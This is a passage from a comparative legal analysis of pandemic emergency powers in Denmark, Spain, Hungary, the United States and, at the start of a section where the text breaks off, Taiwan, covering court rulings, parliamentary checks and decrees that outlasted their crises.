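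In July 2022 the majority on the parliamentary committee, made up of Frederiksen's party and its allies, expressed serious criticism of her but declined to seek her prosecution before the special court for ministers, mainly on the ground that she had lacked intent. But according to Nordsøposten, the law on ministers' liability also punishes gross negligence, which the commission had expressly not assessed. The opposition wanted independent lawyers to examine the question, but the majority refused. One member who also opposed the idea argued that legal advice would not change how the parties voted. That may be true, but the advice would at least have given the public an independent view.

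One of the government's allies, the Social Liberals, threatened a vote of no confidence unless Frederiksen called an early election. She called one for 1 November 2022 and remained prime minister afterwards.

When the parties agreed on compensation in 2021, they expected a total cost of 15.6 to 18.8 billion kroner. The estimate has kept growing, and B.T. reports that the latest, from early 2026, is 29.1 billion, including demolition and administration. That is nearly 2,000 kroner for each of the 15 million animals. According to a breakdown published by Folketinget, compensation for closing businesses is about 17.3 billion, of which 13.3 billion is for mink farmers and 4 billion for firms that depended on them.

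The authorities expect to decide the last claims in 2028. They had demolished 332 of about 1,400 farms by September 2026, according to *EU-nej til forlænget statsstøtte forsinker minkerstatninger* (B.T., 2026). *Minkavl i Danmark forbydes* (Ipsen, 2026) reports that only seven mink farms still operate and that they must close by August 2029 because the government will not seek an exemption from European Union rules. More than 200 breeders may have further claims. In November 2026 the responsible minister could not tell Folketinget what these might cost, according to *DD-beskyldning om tillidsbrud i regeringens kovending i minksagen* (Wolfenberg, 2026).

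### The 2021 Epidemic Act

Denmark also replaced the epidemic law it had rushed through in March 2020. Under the new Epidemic Act, in force since March 2021, the health minister can impose the widest restrictions only against a disease classified as a critical threat to society. An expert commission advises on the classification and the restrictions. The minister must then submit both to a committee of Folketinget, the Danish parliament, and cannot proceed if a majority of the committee objects. In an urgent case the minister may act first, but must withdraw the rules if the committee then objects.

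This is a stronger check than the English one, because politicians outside the government normally see the rules before they take effect. It is also quick, since a committee can meet within hours. But the government only has to avoid a majority against it, which a prime minister with secure allies can usually do. The committee's veto also covers only rules made under the Epidemic Act, so it would not necessarily have stopped the mink order, which ministers announced without using any statute that could authorize it.

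### How the two cases differ

New Zealand's orders lacked legal force because Bloomfield had not used a power he already held, and he could have fixed this in an afternoon. Denmark's ministers had no such power, and only the parliament, Folketinget, could grant it.

Neither government was candid. New Zealand published its closure order, so a careful reader could have compared it with the announcements. But officials presented the order of 3 April as a clarification, and the government later denied in court that there had been any gap in its legal authority. Denmark's government admitted the gap within four days, but for three of those days a minister who knew about it let farmers go on believing they had to kill their animals.

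The harm was also more lasting in Denmark. New Zealanders lost nine days of freedom that a lawful order could have taken anyway, and their lockdown was temporary. No later law could restore Denmark's mink or, in practice, its mink industry. Governments therefore have most reason to check the law before giving an order they cannot reverse, but the Danish government took less care over the cull than over restrictions it could have lifted later.

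Later parliamentary approval mattered little in either country. New Zealand's Parliament never retroactively approved the nine days. Denmark's law of December 2020 gave the policy a legal basis, but rejecting it could not have undone the killing, and the Mink Commission still found the original order unlawful. Folketinget had more influence in November, when the government lacked the three-quarters majority it needed to fix the legal problem quickly.

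Nobody in New Zealand appears to have been punished for the mistake. That is defensible given the modest harm and the court's findings. In Denmark, a minister lost his job and senior officials faced possible discipline. Frederiksen, who led the decision, received only political criticism.

### Did officials break the law knowingly?

The New Zealand case does not fit Gross's model of open law-breaking followed by public judgment. Officials believed they were acting lawfully, or did not think about whether they were, and the government defended the announcements in court instead of asking anyone to excuse them.

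The Danish case comes closer to meeting Gross's test, but it fails a different part of it at each stage. On 4 November the ministers did not know that they lacked the power. From 5 to 7 November Jensen knew and kept quiet. On 8 November he approved a press statement saying that the government had judged the matter too urgent to wait for new legislation. Gross would require almost exactly this justification, but the commission found it untrue because the government had made no such judgment.

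The two cases suggest a practical limit to Gross's theory, because fear of the verdict cannot restrain an official who does not realize that an order is illegal. But two cases cannot refute a theory about what officials should do, and Gross had graver dilemmas in mind. Neither case supports Dyzenhaus's worry that officials would come to count on an indemnity, since there is no sign that anyone was thinking about one.

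Requiring governments to name the legal basis of every emergency order when they announce it would address this more directly. In New Zealand, someone drafting the announcement would have had to find the power to keep people at home, and would probably have noticed that Bloomfield had not used it. In Denmark, the drafter would have come back to the warnings of September and October. Following the rule would take very little time, even when ministers had only one evening to decide.

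## Spain and Hungary: constitutional states of emergency

The constitutions of Spain and Hungary list different kinds of emergency and attach different powers to each, so both governments could name a legal basis for their measures from the first day. Sixteen months later, Spain's Constitutional Court decided that the government had used the wrong kind of emergency to confine people to their homes. The court abandoned the reasoning behind that decision in 2024. Hungary's government kept its emergency going after the pandemic by basing it on the war in Ukraine instead, and ruled partly by decree until May 2026.

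### Spain's three states

Presno Linera and García Majado, constitutional lawyers at the University of Oviedo, explain the three states of emergency in Article 116 of the Spanish Constitution:

| | Intended for | Who declares it | Effect on rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of alarm | Catastrophes and crises such as epidemics | The government, for up to 15 days; only Congress can extend it | Can restrict rights but not suspend them |
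| State of exception | Severe disturbances of public order | The government, once Congress has authorized it | Can suspend some rights |
| State of siege | Attacks on Spain's sovereignty | Congress | Can suspend some rights |

When the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, extends a state of alarm, it can also change the scope of the measures. A 1981 law sets out the details and lets the government limit people's movement "at specified times and places" during a state of alarm.

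The government can therefore use the milder powers at once in a natural disaster or an epidemic, but it has to ask Congress before using the harsher ones.

### The lockdown of March 2020

Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez's government declared a state of alarm on 14 March 2020, 44 days after WHO declared a PHEIC. The choice caused little controversy at the time. According to Garrido López's *Restricción intensa versus suspensión de derechos fundamentales en situaciones de emergencia* (2026), a 1986 health law allowed "necessary measures" against contagious disease but was too weak a legal basis for confining the whole population. The leader of the far-right party Vox was the first party leader to ask for a state of alarm, and the leaders of two other opposition parties followed. Nobody asked for a state of exception, which seemed to be meant for riots.

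Article 7 of the decree let people use streets and public spaces only for listed purposes, such as buying food, going to work, getting medical care or looking after a dependent person. The list ended with an open clause for similar activities. Other articles closed schools and most shops.

Congress approved the first extension on 25 March with 321 votes out of 350, including those of all 52 Vox deputies. The next two extensions received 270 and 269 votes. In the first eight weeks, the daily growth in infections fell from 42 percent to less than 1 percent, although some of that fall would probably have happened without a decree. The state of alarm ended on 21 June after six extensions, according to Spain in English.

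On 28 April, a month after voting for the first extension, the Vox deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the lockdown.

### Restricting or suspending a right

The court ruled on 14 July 2021, by six votes to five, that the main lockdown provisions were unconstitutional. Euronews' *Spain's first national lockdown order was unconstitutional, rules top court* (2021) reported that the court did not question the need for the measures. Vox had not challenged the declaration of the state of alarm. The main question was whether Article 7 had restricted freedom of movement or suspended it.

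A restriction narrows a right, and courts ask whether it is proportionate, while a suspension temporarily removes the right's protection. The majority treated the difference as one of degree. In its view, a rule that applied to everyone and allowed people to go out only by exception amounted to a suspension, whatever the government called it. The state of alarm could not authorize a suspension, so the majority did not need to test whether the lockdown was proportionate, though it accepted elsewhere in the judgment that the measure had been necessary and suitable.

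All five dissenting judges thought the lockdown was a severe restriction that the state of alarm allowed. Judge Xiol Ríos argued that a right is suspended only when the constitutional rule protecting it temporarily loses its force. In his view, that had not happened, because the decree did not repeal freedom of movement and people could still go to court to defend it. He added that the choice between a state of alarm and a state of exception depends on whether the crisis is political, not on its severity. Conde Pumpido (2021) wrote in his dissent that the majority had misunderstood the constitutional categories and that the ruling disarmed the state against pandemics.

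The dissenters had the better argument, mainly because the majority did not apply its own test consistently. The majority accepted that the decree had restricted business activity very intensely, but upheld the closures as proportionate. If it had called them a suspension, no emergency regime could have authorized them, because the Constitution does not let the government suspend the freedom to run a business even in a state of exception or siege. The judges also upheld school closures without first asking whether they were a suspension.

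The majority reasonably worried that if only the formal label mattered, a government could impose extreme measures under a state of alarm without first asking Congress.

### Was the state of exception a practical alternative?

The majority suggested that the government could have declared a state of exception, because the pandemic's effects were grave enough to count as a crisis of public order. That would have required a vote before the government could order people to stay at home. Infections were growing by 42 percent a day, so they would have nearly tripled during a three-day delay.

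The state of exception, which the court preferred, would have taken longer to start. But a Congress that could produce 321 votes would probably have met quickly, and the government could have used the state of alarm for milder measures in the meantime. The Constitution also limits a state of exception to thirty days, with an extension of another thirty. One declared on 14 March would have run out in mid-May, about five weeks before the state of alarm ended, and that might have been too early.

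### Fines after the ruling

The Tribunal Constitucional (2021) ruled more than a year after the lockdown had ended. It decided the case anyway because, it said, temporary measures would otherwise escape constitutional review.

The ruling let people seek a review of criminal or administrative penalties that rested solely on the void provisions, including fines already paid, which could reduce or cancel them. Euro Weekly News' *Spain's first Covid lockdown was unconstitutional, court rules* (2021) reported that all fines for breaking the rules would be dropped, but the court's wording was narrower. The ruling did not let people claim damages from the state, so those who had obeyed the rules could gain nothing from it.

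### Six months in one vote

The Spanish government declared another nationwide state of alarm on 25 October 2020. It imposed a curfew from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., limited travel into and out of regions, and left much of the detail to the regional presidents. Four days later Congress authorized a six-month extension, until 9 May 2021.

Vox sued again, and on 27 October 2021 the court found the six-month extension and the delegation to the regions unconstitutional, by six votes to four according to El Nacional. It upheld the curfew and the regional closures. The judges reasoned that the curfew was not a suspension because it applied for only seven hours, at night. Garrido López objects that during those hours the rule was as strict as the one in March, with the same exceptions, and he is right that the two judgments are hard to reconcile.

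The part of the October ruling about Congress seems to me sounder and more useful than the theory of suspension.

The fifteen-day limit requires a government to return to Congress and defend its measures while they are in force. A single six-month extension removed that obligation for the whole winter. Congress had agreed to the extension, so the judges were partly protecting it from its own decision. A few weeks earlier, they had also ruled against the so-called closure of Congress during the first wave.

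### The court changes its mind

The court's theory of suspension lasted a little over three years. In 2021 the region of Galicia amended its health law to let officials confine people, limit gatherings and require vaccination in an epidemic without a state of alarm. Vox challenged the law using the court's July 2021 argument that measures this intense were suspensions.

On 5 November 2024 the court struck down the Galician provisions on a different ground, that only a special type of national statute can regulate the essentials of fundamental rights. It also expressly overruled its earlier doctrine. A suspension now exists only when Spain formally declares a state of exception or siege and lifts the right's guarantees. Any other limit, however severe, is a restriction and must be proportionate. The court had already been moving in this direction in 2023 and 2024, when it upheld bans on demonstrations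 and judges' orders to vaccinate children and incapacitated adults against their guardians' wishes, without asking whether these measures were severe enough to be suspensions.

Five judges agreed with the result but warned that a government could now avoid Congress's prior consent simply by not declaring a suspension. Garrido López replies that a restricted right stays enforceable in court, so the government faces more judicial control than it would in a state of exception. His reply is convincing about the law, but judicial control of the lockdown took sixteen months. The vote in Congress after fifteen days is a faster check, which is a good reason to keep extensions short.

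### Hungary's state of danger

In 2020, Hungary's constitution, the Fundamental Law, listed six kinds of emergency. The government chose the "state of danger", which it could declare without parliament in a natural disaster or industrial accident. The provision did not mention epidemics, so the legal basis was doubtful from the start. The government declared the state of danger on 11 March, 41 days after the WHO declared a PHEIC.

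In a state of danger, the government can issue emergency decrees that override acts of parliament. Each decree lapsed after 15 days unless parliament authorized the government to extend it (Horváth 2026, *Government by Decree*). On paper this was a strong safeguard, because the government would have had to keep seeking parliament's approval.

Hungary's Enabling Act of 30 March 2020 removed most of the force of the requirement that parliament approve extensions of emergency decrees. Parliament approved the extension of all such decrees in advance, including those the government had not yet written, until the state of danger ended. The Act had no end date, and the government would decide when the danger was over. One critic compared the Act to the law that gave Hitler dictatorial powers in 1933.

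The government answered that parliament was still sitting and could withdraw its authorization at any time. This was legally correct, and it distinguishes the Act from a law that closes parliament. But the Act kept decrees in force unless parliament acted to end them, whereas the 15-day rule had required parliament's approval to extend them. The governing parties held two-thirds of the seats, so the opposition had no realistic way to force a withdrawal.

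In June, parliament repealed the Act and the first state of danger ended after a hundred days. Gergely Gulyás, a senior minister, said, "We are now ending it sooner than most European countries," as quoted in Telex's *They announced the end of the special legal order five years ago* (2025). For a few months, the worst predictions about the emergency looked wrong.

### From the pandemic to the war

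The government declared a new state of danger in November 2020, as the second wave of infections arrived, and kept it in force in early 2022 after lifting most health restrictions. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the government used this pandemic emergency to respond to the war. Horváth counts 44 emergency decrees over the next three months, at least two-thirds of which clearly dealt with the war, on matters such as housing refugees and limiting grain exports. Many of these measures were sensible, but their formal legal basis was still the pandemic.

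In May 2022 Hungary's parliament amended the Fundamental Law so that a war or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger. The government declared one the same day. It overlapped with the pandemic emergency for a week, and another decree carried 37 pandemic-era decrees over into the wartime emergency.

From November 2022 a declaration lasted only 30 days, but parliament could authorize extensions of up to 180 days each, with no limit on their number, and it repeatedly did so. Horváth found that the last three authorizing laws he examined were almost identical, including the statement that the consequences of the war "have not changed in the recent period".

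The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023), a human rights organization, called the war a pretext for keeping the powers. That charge is too harsh for the spring of 2022, since Hungary borders Ukraine and had to act quickly when refugees arrived. It is much more plausible for the later years. No European country other than Hungary and Ukraine declared a constitutional emergency over the war, and Poland and the Baltic states, which the war affected more directly, managed with ordinary law.

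### Sightseeing buses and garden waste

Horváth examined all 3,160 government decrees issued between 11 March 2020 and the end of 2024. Of these, 1,081 were emergency decrees, and 455 of them departed from existing acts of parliament. He identified at least a hundred with no clear connection to the pandemic or the war. Examples include:

- **April 2020:** a special economic zone in the town of Göd, where Samsung wanted to make a large investment that the local council opposed. The government said it was protecting jobs during the pandemic.
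- **December 2020:** a decree that in effect allowed people to burn garden waste.
- **February 2022:** limits on teachers' right to strike, issued under the pandemic emergency.
- **April 2023:** permission to hold public hearings without the public present, because of the war. Residents of some towns had been protesting against planned battery factories.
- **May 2023:** a cut in value added tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses, from 27 to 5 percent, also because of the war.

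On 3 February 2026 the government went further and used an emergency decree to end pending lawsuits against the state over a levy that local councils had to pay it, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old*. The city of Budapest had brought one of the cases.

A hundred decrees are about a tenth of the total, and not all of the rest were abuses. The share of emergency decrees among all government decrees broadly followed the course of the two crises, from more than half in the first wave of the pandemic to less than a fifth for most of 2024. Horváth also acknowledges that the law allowed decrees to protect economic stability, which, read generously, could cover many of the tax measures.

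Horváth found that the government had published explanations for only ten of the 1,081 decrees. In the explanation for limiting teachers' strikes, the government began by attacking the trade unions and did not show how the limits would help against the virus.

### Why one parliament was a check and the other was not

Both governments obtained the parliamentary votes their constitutions required, but Sánchez led a minority government and needed other parties' support to extend the state of alarm. His support fell by 51 votes between the first and second extensions. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, could rely on two-thirds of parliament for every renewal. Ackerman's scheme of rising majorities would eventually have required more than two-thirds.

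The length of the extensions mattered less than who controlled the vote. Hungary's parliament renewed the emergency for 180 days at a time, about as long as the extension that Spain's court struck down. A shorter period would have given the Hungarian opposition more debates, but it still would have lacked the votes to block a renewal.

Spain's judges ruled late and contradicted themselves, but they ruled against a sitting government twice in four months. Hungary's Constitutional Court was consistently cautious about emergency measures, and by the time of Horváth's study the governing majority had elected all the court's members.

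Listing emergencies in advance gave little protection against a government that could change the list. Orbán's majority could amend the Fundamental Law, so it added war as a ground when it needed a new one. A stricter rule might make every decree lapse when its original ground ends, and require parliament to re-enact any that are still needed one by one, with published reasons. The Hungarian majority could still have re-enacted them all, but it would have had to explain publicly how each decree related to the war, including those on sightseeing buses.

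### The end of rule by decree

Orbán's party lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Tisza, led by Péter Magyar. The state of danger lapsed on 14 May. By then, Hungary had spent about five years and nine months under successive states of danger, with a single break of less than five months in 2020. No court or parliamentary revolt had ended the emergency, and nobody can say how much it influenced voters.

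According to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026), Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency until 31 May because about 160 emergency decrees were still in force and would otherwise all become invalid at once. The outgoing government declined. At its first sitting, on 9 May, the new parliament turned emergency decrees into ordinary law, keeping measures such as subsidized fuel prices, limits on shops' profit margins and a pause on loan payments for some farmers.

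Emergency rule had not returned to Hungary by November 2026. EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026) reported that the European Commission noted its end that month but still had concerns about corruption and judicial oversight. Some emergency measures outlived emergency rule, as Gross had feared. The new parliament can amend or repeal them in the normal way, but it adopted them in a single vote, five days before they would have lapsed.

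## The United States: old statutes applied to a new disease

American officials mostly relied on existing statutes, many of them decades old and some loosely worded, whereas Hungary's government changed its constitution when it needed a new ground for emergency rule. The American statutes let officials act quickly in 2020, but courts later stopped several of the boldest measures because the statutes did not clearly authorize them.

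### State and federal powers

States hold most of the power to protect public health. They have a general authority, known as the police power, to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of their people, and the federal government has no equivalent. In 2020 governors used the police power to order people to stay at home. *Following the Science?*, a study of their decisions, counts 42 governors who did so, all within 19 days. California's order came first, on 19 March, 49 days after WHO declared a PHEIC.

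The leading case on the police power is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak, the city of Cambridge required adults to be vaccinated, and Henning Jacobson was fined five dollars for refusing. The Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two, and said that judges should intervene only if a health measure has no real or substantial relation to its purpose, or plainly violates basic rights. Many courts cited the case in 2020 to uphold restrictions, but in November the Supreme Court blocked New York's limits of 10 or 25 people at worship in its worst-affected areas, where the state treated some businesses more leniently. *Jacobson* was an easier case than many that followed, because the Massachusetts statute expressly allowed local health boards to require vaccination.

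The federal government made two main emergency declarations in early 2020, neither of which confined anyone. On 31 January the health secretary declared a public health emergency, which mainly frees money and relaxes rules for health programmes. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it without limit. On 13 March President Donald Trump declared a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Together, the declarations let the health department waive many conditions of Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance schemes.

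A national emergency continues as long as the president renews it each year. Congress can end it by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. In *Arizona v. Mayorkas*, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch (2023) recalls that Congress passed the National Emergencies Act after finding that some emergencies had outlived their causes by decades. He observes that the number of declared emergencies has only grown since. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 by a joint resolution that the president signed.

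### The eviction moratorium

Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944 is the closest thing to a general federal power against disease. Its first sentence lets the Surgeon General make the regulations he judges necessary to stop diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. For that purpose, the second sentence allows inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals or articles, "and other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now exercises this power.

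In March 2020 Congress imposed a 120-day ban on evictions from homes with federal support or federally backed loans. The ban expired in July, and Congress did not renew it. CDC's *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions To Prevent the Further Spread of COVID-19* (2020) replaced it on 4 September and covered rented homes across the country, except where local rules protected tenants at least as well.

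CDC reasoned that people who lose their homes often move in with others or go to shelters, where the virus spreads easily. In one survey, 32 percent of renters said they would move in with friends or family if evicted. About 15 percent of all moves cross a state line, which mattered because section 361 concerns spread between states. CDC also cited an estimate that 30 to 40 million people could be at risk of eviction, compared with about 900,000 renters evicted in a normal year. Not everyone at risk would have been evicted, so the comparison probably exaggerates the increase in evictions that CDC was trying to prevent.

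To qualify for protection from eviction, tenants had to declare under penalty of perjury that they had lost income or faced very high medical costs, had sought government help, were paying what they could and had nowhere else suitable to go. The income limit for most single people was $99,000. Tenants still owed the rent, and landlords could charge interest on it. A landlord who broke the order risked a large fine or a year in jail. CDC issued the order without first asking for public comment because, it said, delay would spread the disease.

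The order was supposed to last four months, but it remained in force, with one short break, for almost a year:

- **December 2020:** Congress extended it by a month, to the end of January 2021.
- **January to June 2021:** CDC extended it three times, finally to 31 July.
- **5 May:** A federal judge in Washington ruled that CDC had no authority to issue it, but then suspended the ruling while the government appealed.
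- **29 June:** The Supreme Court left that suspension in place by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, thought the order unlawful but was willing to let it run for its last few weeks while rental aid reached tenants.
- **3 August:** Three days after the order expired, CDC imposed a new one in counties with substantial or high transmission. Within weeks these made up more than 90 percent of all counties.
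- **26 August:** The Supreme Court ended the moratorium.

The August order came close to the open law-breaking that Gross describes. President Joe Biden admitted that most constitutional scholars doubted it would survive in court, but said the litigation would allow time to distribute the aid. But he did not concede that the order was illegal, and some scholars had told him it might be valid.

### What the Supreme Court decided

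The justices split six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, and decided the case without oral argument. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) reads the examples in the second sentence of section 361 as limiting the first sentence. Fumigation and disinfection, two of those examples, attack the disease directly. An eviction spreads it between states only if an infected tenant moves to another state, and the majority considered that connection too remote.

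The majority added that even if the text were ambiguous, Congress must speak clearly when it gives an agency powers of "vast economic and political significance". The moratorium covered at least 80 percent of the country, including 6 to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction, and it intruded on landlord-tenant law, which belongs mainly to the states. The majority also saw no limit to CDC's reading of the statute, and asked whether it would let the agency order free grocery deliveries to the sick or free computers for people working from home. Earlier regulations under section 361 had mostly dealt with quarantine and disease-carrying animals, such as the small turtles banned in 1975.

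Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent gave reasons to read section 361 more broadly. Its second sentence ends with "other measures", and one of the drafters told Congress in 1944 that the sentence was included to expressly authorize inspections and other enforcement steps. Health officials had also restricted evictions during an influenza outbreak in 1920. Breyer added that the section permits quarantine, which arguably restricts people more than a limit on evictions does, and that Congress cited the section by number when it extended CDC's order in December 2020.

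I'm not persuaded that quarantine helps his case much, because other parts of section 361 expressly cover detention and limit it to diseases the president has listed.

The December 2020 vote is a better argument, since it looks like Congress ratified the moratorium after the fact. But Congress approved only one month of it and did not act again when the moratorium was about to expire in July 2021.

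### Vaccination at work

The Court applied similar reasoning to vaccination in *NFIB v. OSHA* in January 2022. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had ordered employers with at least 100 staff to make sure workers either got vaccinated or wore masks and took weekly tests. The rule covered about 84 million people. A 1970 law lets OSHA issue an emergency standard without the usual public comment if workers face a grave danger.

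Six justices blocked the rule. They held that the 1970 law covers workplace dangers, while people can catch COVID-19 anywhere. They added that OSHA could still regulate jobs with a special risk, such as laboratory work with the virus. The three dissenters replied that the virus was a serious danger in most workplaces, even if people also faced it elsewhere. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to allow a vaccination rule for staff at health facilities that receive Medicare or Medicaid money. In that case, a statute let the health secretary set conditions for patients' health and safety, and hospitals already had to follow infection-control rules.

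The vaccination ruling came about ten weeks after OSHA issued its rule and three days after the agency began enforcing all of it except the testing requirement. Landlords waited almost a year for a ruling on the eviction moratorium.

### Border expulsions under Title 42

Section 265 of Title 42 of the US Code, which descends from an 1893 quarantine law, lets health officials prohibit the "introduction of persons and property" from foreign countries where a disease creates a serious danger. *The Afterlife of “Title 42”* (Neuman, 2025) reports that the government had used the power only once before 2020, in 1929, when it regulated ships carrying passengers from China and the Philippines during a meningitis outbreak. Those rules applied to American citizens too, and nobody used them to expel people.

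In March 2020 CDC issued an order under section 265 that let border agents expel people who arrived without valid documents, with no hearing and almost no chance to ask for asylum. An accompanying regulation defined "introduction" so broadly that it covered people who had already crossed the border. CDC's experts had refused to draft the order because they saw no public health case for it, so lawyers at the health department wrote it. The order was to last 30 days, but CBS News reports that CDC's director extended it for another month in April and then indefinitely in May.

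The order cited the lack of rapid tests and the danger of crowding people in border stations, both reasonable concerns in March 2020. But when tests became more widely available, CDC did not consider using them as an alternative to expulsion. Border agents did not test the people they expelled, while the land borders stayed open for trade, work and study, with well over 100 million crossings in the year to September 2021. Neuman concludes that health was a pretext for shutting out refugees. He is not neutral, because he signed a court brief against the policy, but the experts' refusal and the uneven treatment of travellers support his conclusion.

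The Biden administration kept the expulsion policy for more than a year. CDC's *Public Health Determination and Order* (2022) set 23 May 2022 as its end date. A group of states sued, and a federal court in Louisiana blocked the change because CDC had not first invited public comment. The government had begun the expulsions without inviting comment, so the emergency measure was easier to start than to stop. Gorsuch notes that the states did not seriously dispute that the health justification had lapsed. They wanted to keep the order because of the number of people arriving at the border.

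Other judges ruled against the policy. In March 2022 an appeals court in Washington held that the government could not expel families without letting them seek protection from persecution, as the American Immigration Council's *Title 42 Expulsions at the Border* (2022) describes. In November a trial judge there declared the whole policy unlawful, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The Supreme Court suspended that ruling in December, so the expulsions continued until the public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023. The Court then dismissed the case as moot. By then agents had carried out about three million expulsions, including repeat expulsions of the same people, and no court had finally settled whether the policy was legal.

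The regulation survived, and the government used it again for Ebola. The entry ban of May 2026 is based on section 265, and CDC's *Update on Title 42 Order* (2026) announced that it would also cover green-card holders (lawful permanent residents). The change was due to lapse in November, but CDC extended it for six months. Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026) gives the new end date as 25 May 2027. American citizens are exempt from the regulation, but a separate order, CDC's *Requirement for Attestation by All Persons Traveling by Air* (2026), makes everyone boarding a flight to the United States sign a statement that they have not been in the DRC in the previous 21 days.

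The Ebola ban fits the wording of section 265 better than the border expulsions did, because it covers travellers from particular countries where a dangerous disease is present. The exception is South Sudan, which had no confirmed cases. IANS's *US extends health entry rule for green-card holders* (2026) reports that CDC justified including South Sudan by pointing to cross-border movement and weak surveillance. The agency also rejected requests to assess travellers individually, saying it lacked the staff.

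### Wisconsin and Michigan

State courts had begun to test emergency powers much earlier. In May 2020 Wisconsin's Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order by four votes to three. The head of the health department had issued the order under a law that allowed "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases". The majority held that an order for the whole population was a general rule, which required a formal procedure with a role for the legislature. It also held that the order exceeded the department's powers. The restrictions ended at once, and cities and counties had to decide whether to impose their own.

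Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, relied on two statutes. A 1976 law required the legislature's consent for any emergency longer than 28 days, and the legislature consented only until 30 April 2020. A 1945 law had no time limit and let the governor issue "reasonable" orders to protect life and property. In October the Michigan Supreme Court held unanimously that the emergency under the 1976 law had expired. By four votes to three, it also struck down the 1945 law because it gave the governor legislative power with almost no guidance on how to use it.

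Within days, Michigan's health department reissued many of the restrictions under the state's public health code. Like British ministers, Michigan's officials could turn to another statute when the first was unavailable. Wisconsin's officials had no substitute at state level, so a similar ruling had a much greater practical effect there.

### Laws against the next emergency order

Lawmakers in 46 states then introduced bills to limit the authority of governors or health officials in the first half of 2021, according to *More states are passing laws limiting authority to respond* (2021). The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022), at Temple University, counted 21 states that passed such laws between January 2021 and July 2022. Typical provisions narrow what an emergency order may cover or let the legislature end it. Kentucky limited many of its governor's emergency orders to 30 days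 unless the legislature approves an extension, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days.

Some proposals would also have strengthened the courts. ALEC's *Emergency Power Limitation Act*, a model bill from a conservative association of state legislators, would require judges to hear challenges quickly and allow only the governor, among state officials, to issue orders that substantially restrict constitutional rights. Faster hearings would have helped in the eviction case, but the limit on who can issue orders could slow a health officer who needs to act on a local outbreak overnight.

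The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, produced the Model Public-Health Emergency Authority Act in 2023. The act gives governors broad powers to issue health orders but requires them to explain their actions. Diller (2024), in *Governors Slightly More Bound?*, argues that a competent governor could easily evade its procedural limits. He considers the act an improvement for states that still have broad emergency laws, but a step backwards for those that have already tightened theirs. It is unclear whether any state has adopted it.

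### Overreach corrected, or capacity lost?

Gorsuch's main lesson is that officials governed by decree for too long while legislatures "too often fell silent". The eviction moratorium and Title 42 support his view, since each outlasted its original deadline by many months. But he lists the pandemic restrictions without weighing them against the deaths officials were trying to prevent. The law professor Stephen Vladeck called his statement "a remarkable jeremiad against COVID mitigation policies", according to the ABA Journal.

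Public health lawyers fear the opposite error. The Network for Public Health Law's *Proposed Limits on Public Health Authority* (2021) predicted that the new state laws would lead to "preventable tragedies". The Network opposed the laws, however, and as of that November the Center for Public Health Law Research (2021) had found no studies of their effects. The danger probably depends on the provision. A legislature's power to end an emergency after a month still lets the governor act on the first day, but a ban on a particular measure, such as closing businesses, applies even if the next disease is far deadlier than COVID-19.

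The federal rulings create a harder problem, because the clear-language rule requires the most explicit authority for the largest measures, and a new kind of crisis may call for measures that no legislator has thought of. Officials can still act quickly under a vague old statute, as the CDC did, and may keep an order in force for a year before they lose in court. Stretching export-control law to cover AI models would carry the same risk. That risk has grown since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

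Congress could reduce this risk by listing the severe measures it can foresee and allowing any others for only 30 days unless it votes to extend them. Under such a law, CDC could have stopped evictions in September 2020 on a secure legal basis, and Congress would have had to decide by early October whether to extend the ban. The border expulsions would have needed a vote in April 2020, when CDC's first order expired.

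## Taiwan, South Korea and cross-country data: did having the law ready help?

American officials fought COVID-19 largely with older statutes written for other diseases. Taiwan had rewritten its laws after SARS in 2003, and South Korea after a MERS outbreak in 2015. Both did far better than the United States or Britain in the first months of the pandemic. Taiwan had recorded 267 cases and two deaths by late March 2020, and only seven deaths by the end of the year. South Korea had one of the largest early outbreaks outside China, but had recorded only about 10,800 cases and 250 deaths by the end of April. Neither government ordered its whole population to stay at home.

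### Taiwan's command center

SARS killed 73 people in Taiwan, and the government was badly organized to fight it. Central and local authorities had overlapping responsibilities, and officials sealed off a Taipei hospital with patients and staff inside. According to *SARS experience* (2020), from Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, the legislature then amended the Communicable Disease Control Act to let the ministry set up a Central Epidemic Command Center with the cabinet's approval. The center's commander directs the epidemic response of government agencies at every level, state-owned companies and private organizations. A permanent national facility opened in January 2005, and health workers have held regular drills since.

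The law also kept a broad power from the SARS period that let officials quarantine people who had been in contact with patients, or take "other necessary measures". In the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 690* (2011), Taiwan's constitutional judges upheld this wording as a basis for compulsory quarantine. The legislature later revised the law, but a contributor to Verfassungsblog notes that critics still found the health authorities' powers too broad.

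The government used this system very early in the pandemic:

- **31 December 2019:** Officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers.
- **15 January 2020:** The health ministry added the new disease to the law's list of notifiable diseases.
- **20 January:** The command center opened, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case.
- **23 and 24 January:** Taiwan barred residents of Wuhan and banned the export of medical masks. Rationing of masks followed within weeks.
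- **6 February:** It barred all Chinese visitors.
- **27 February:** The premier raised the command center to its highest level, as Verfassungsblog reports.

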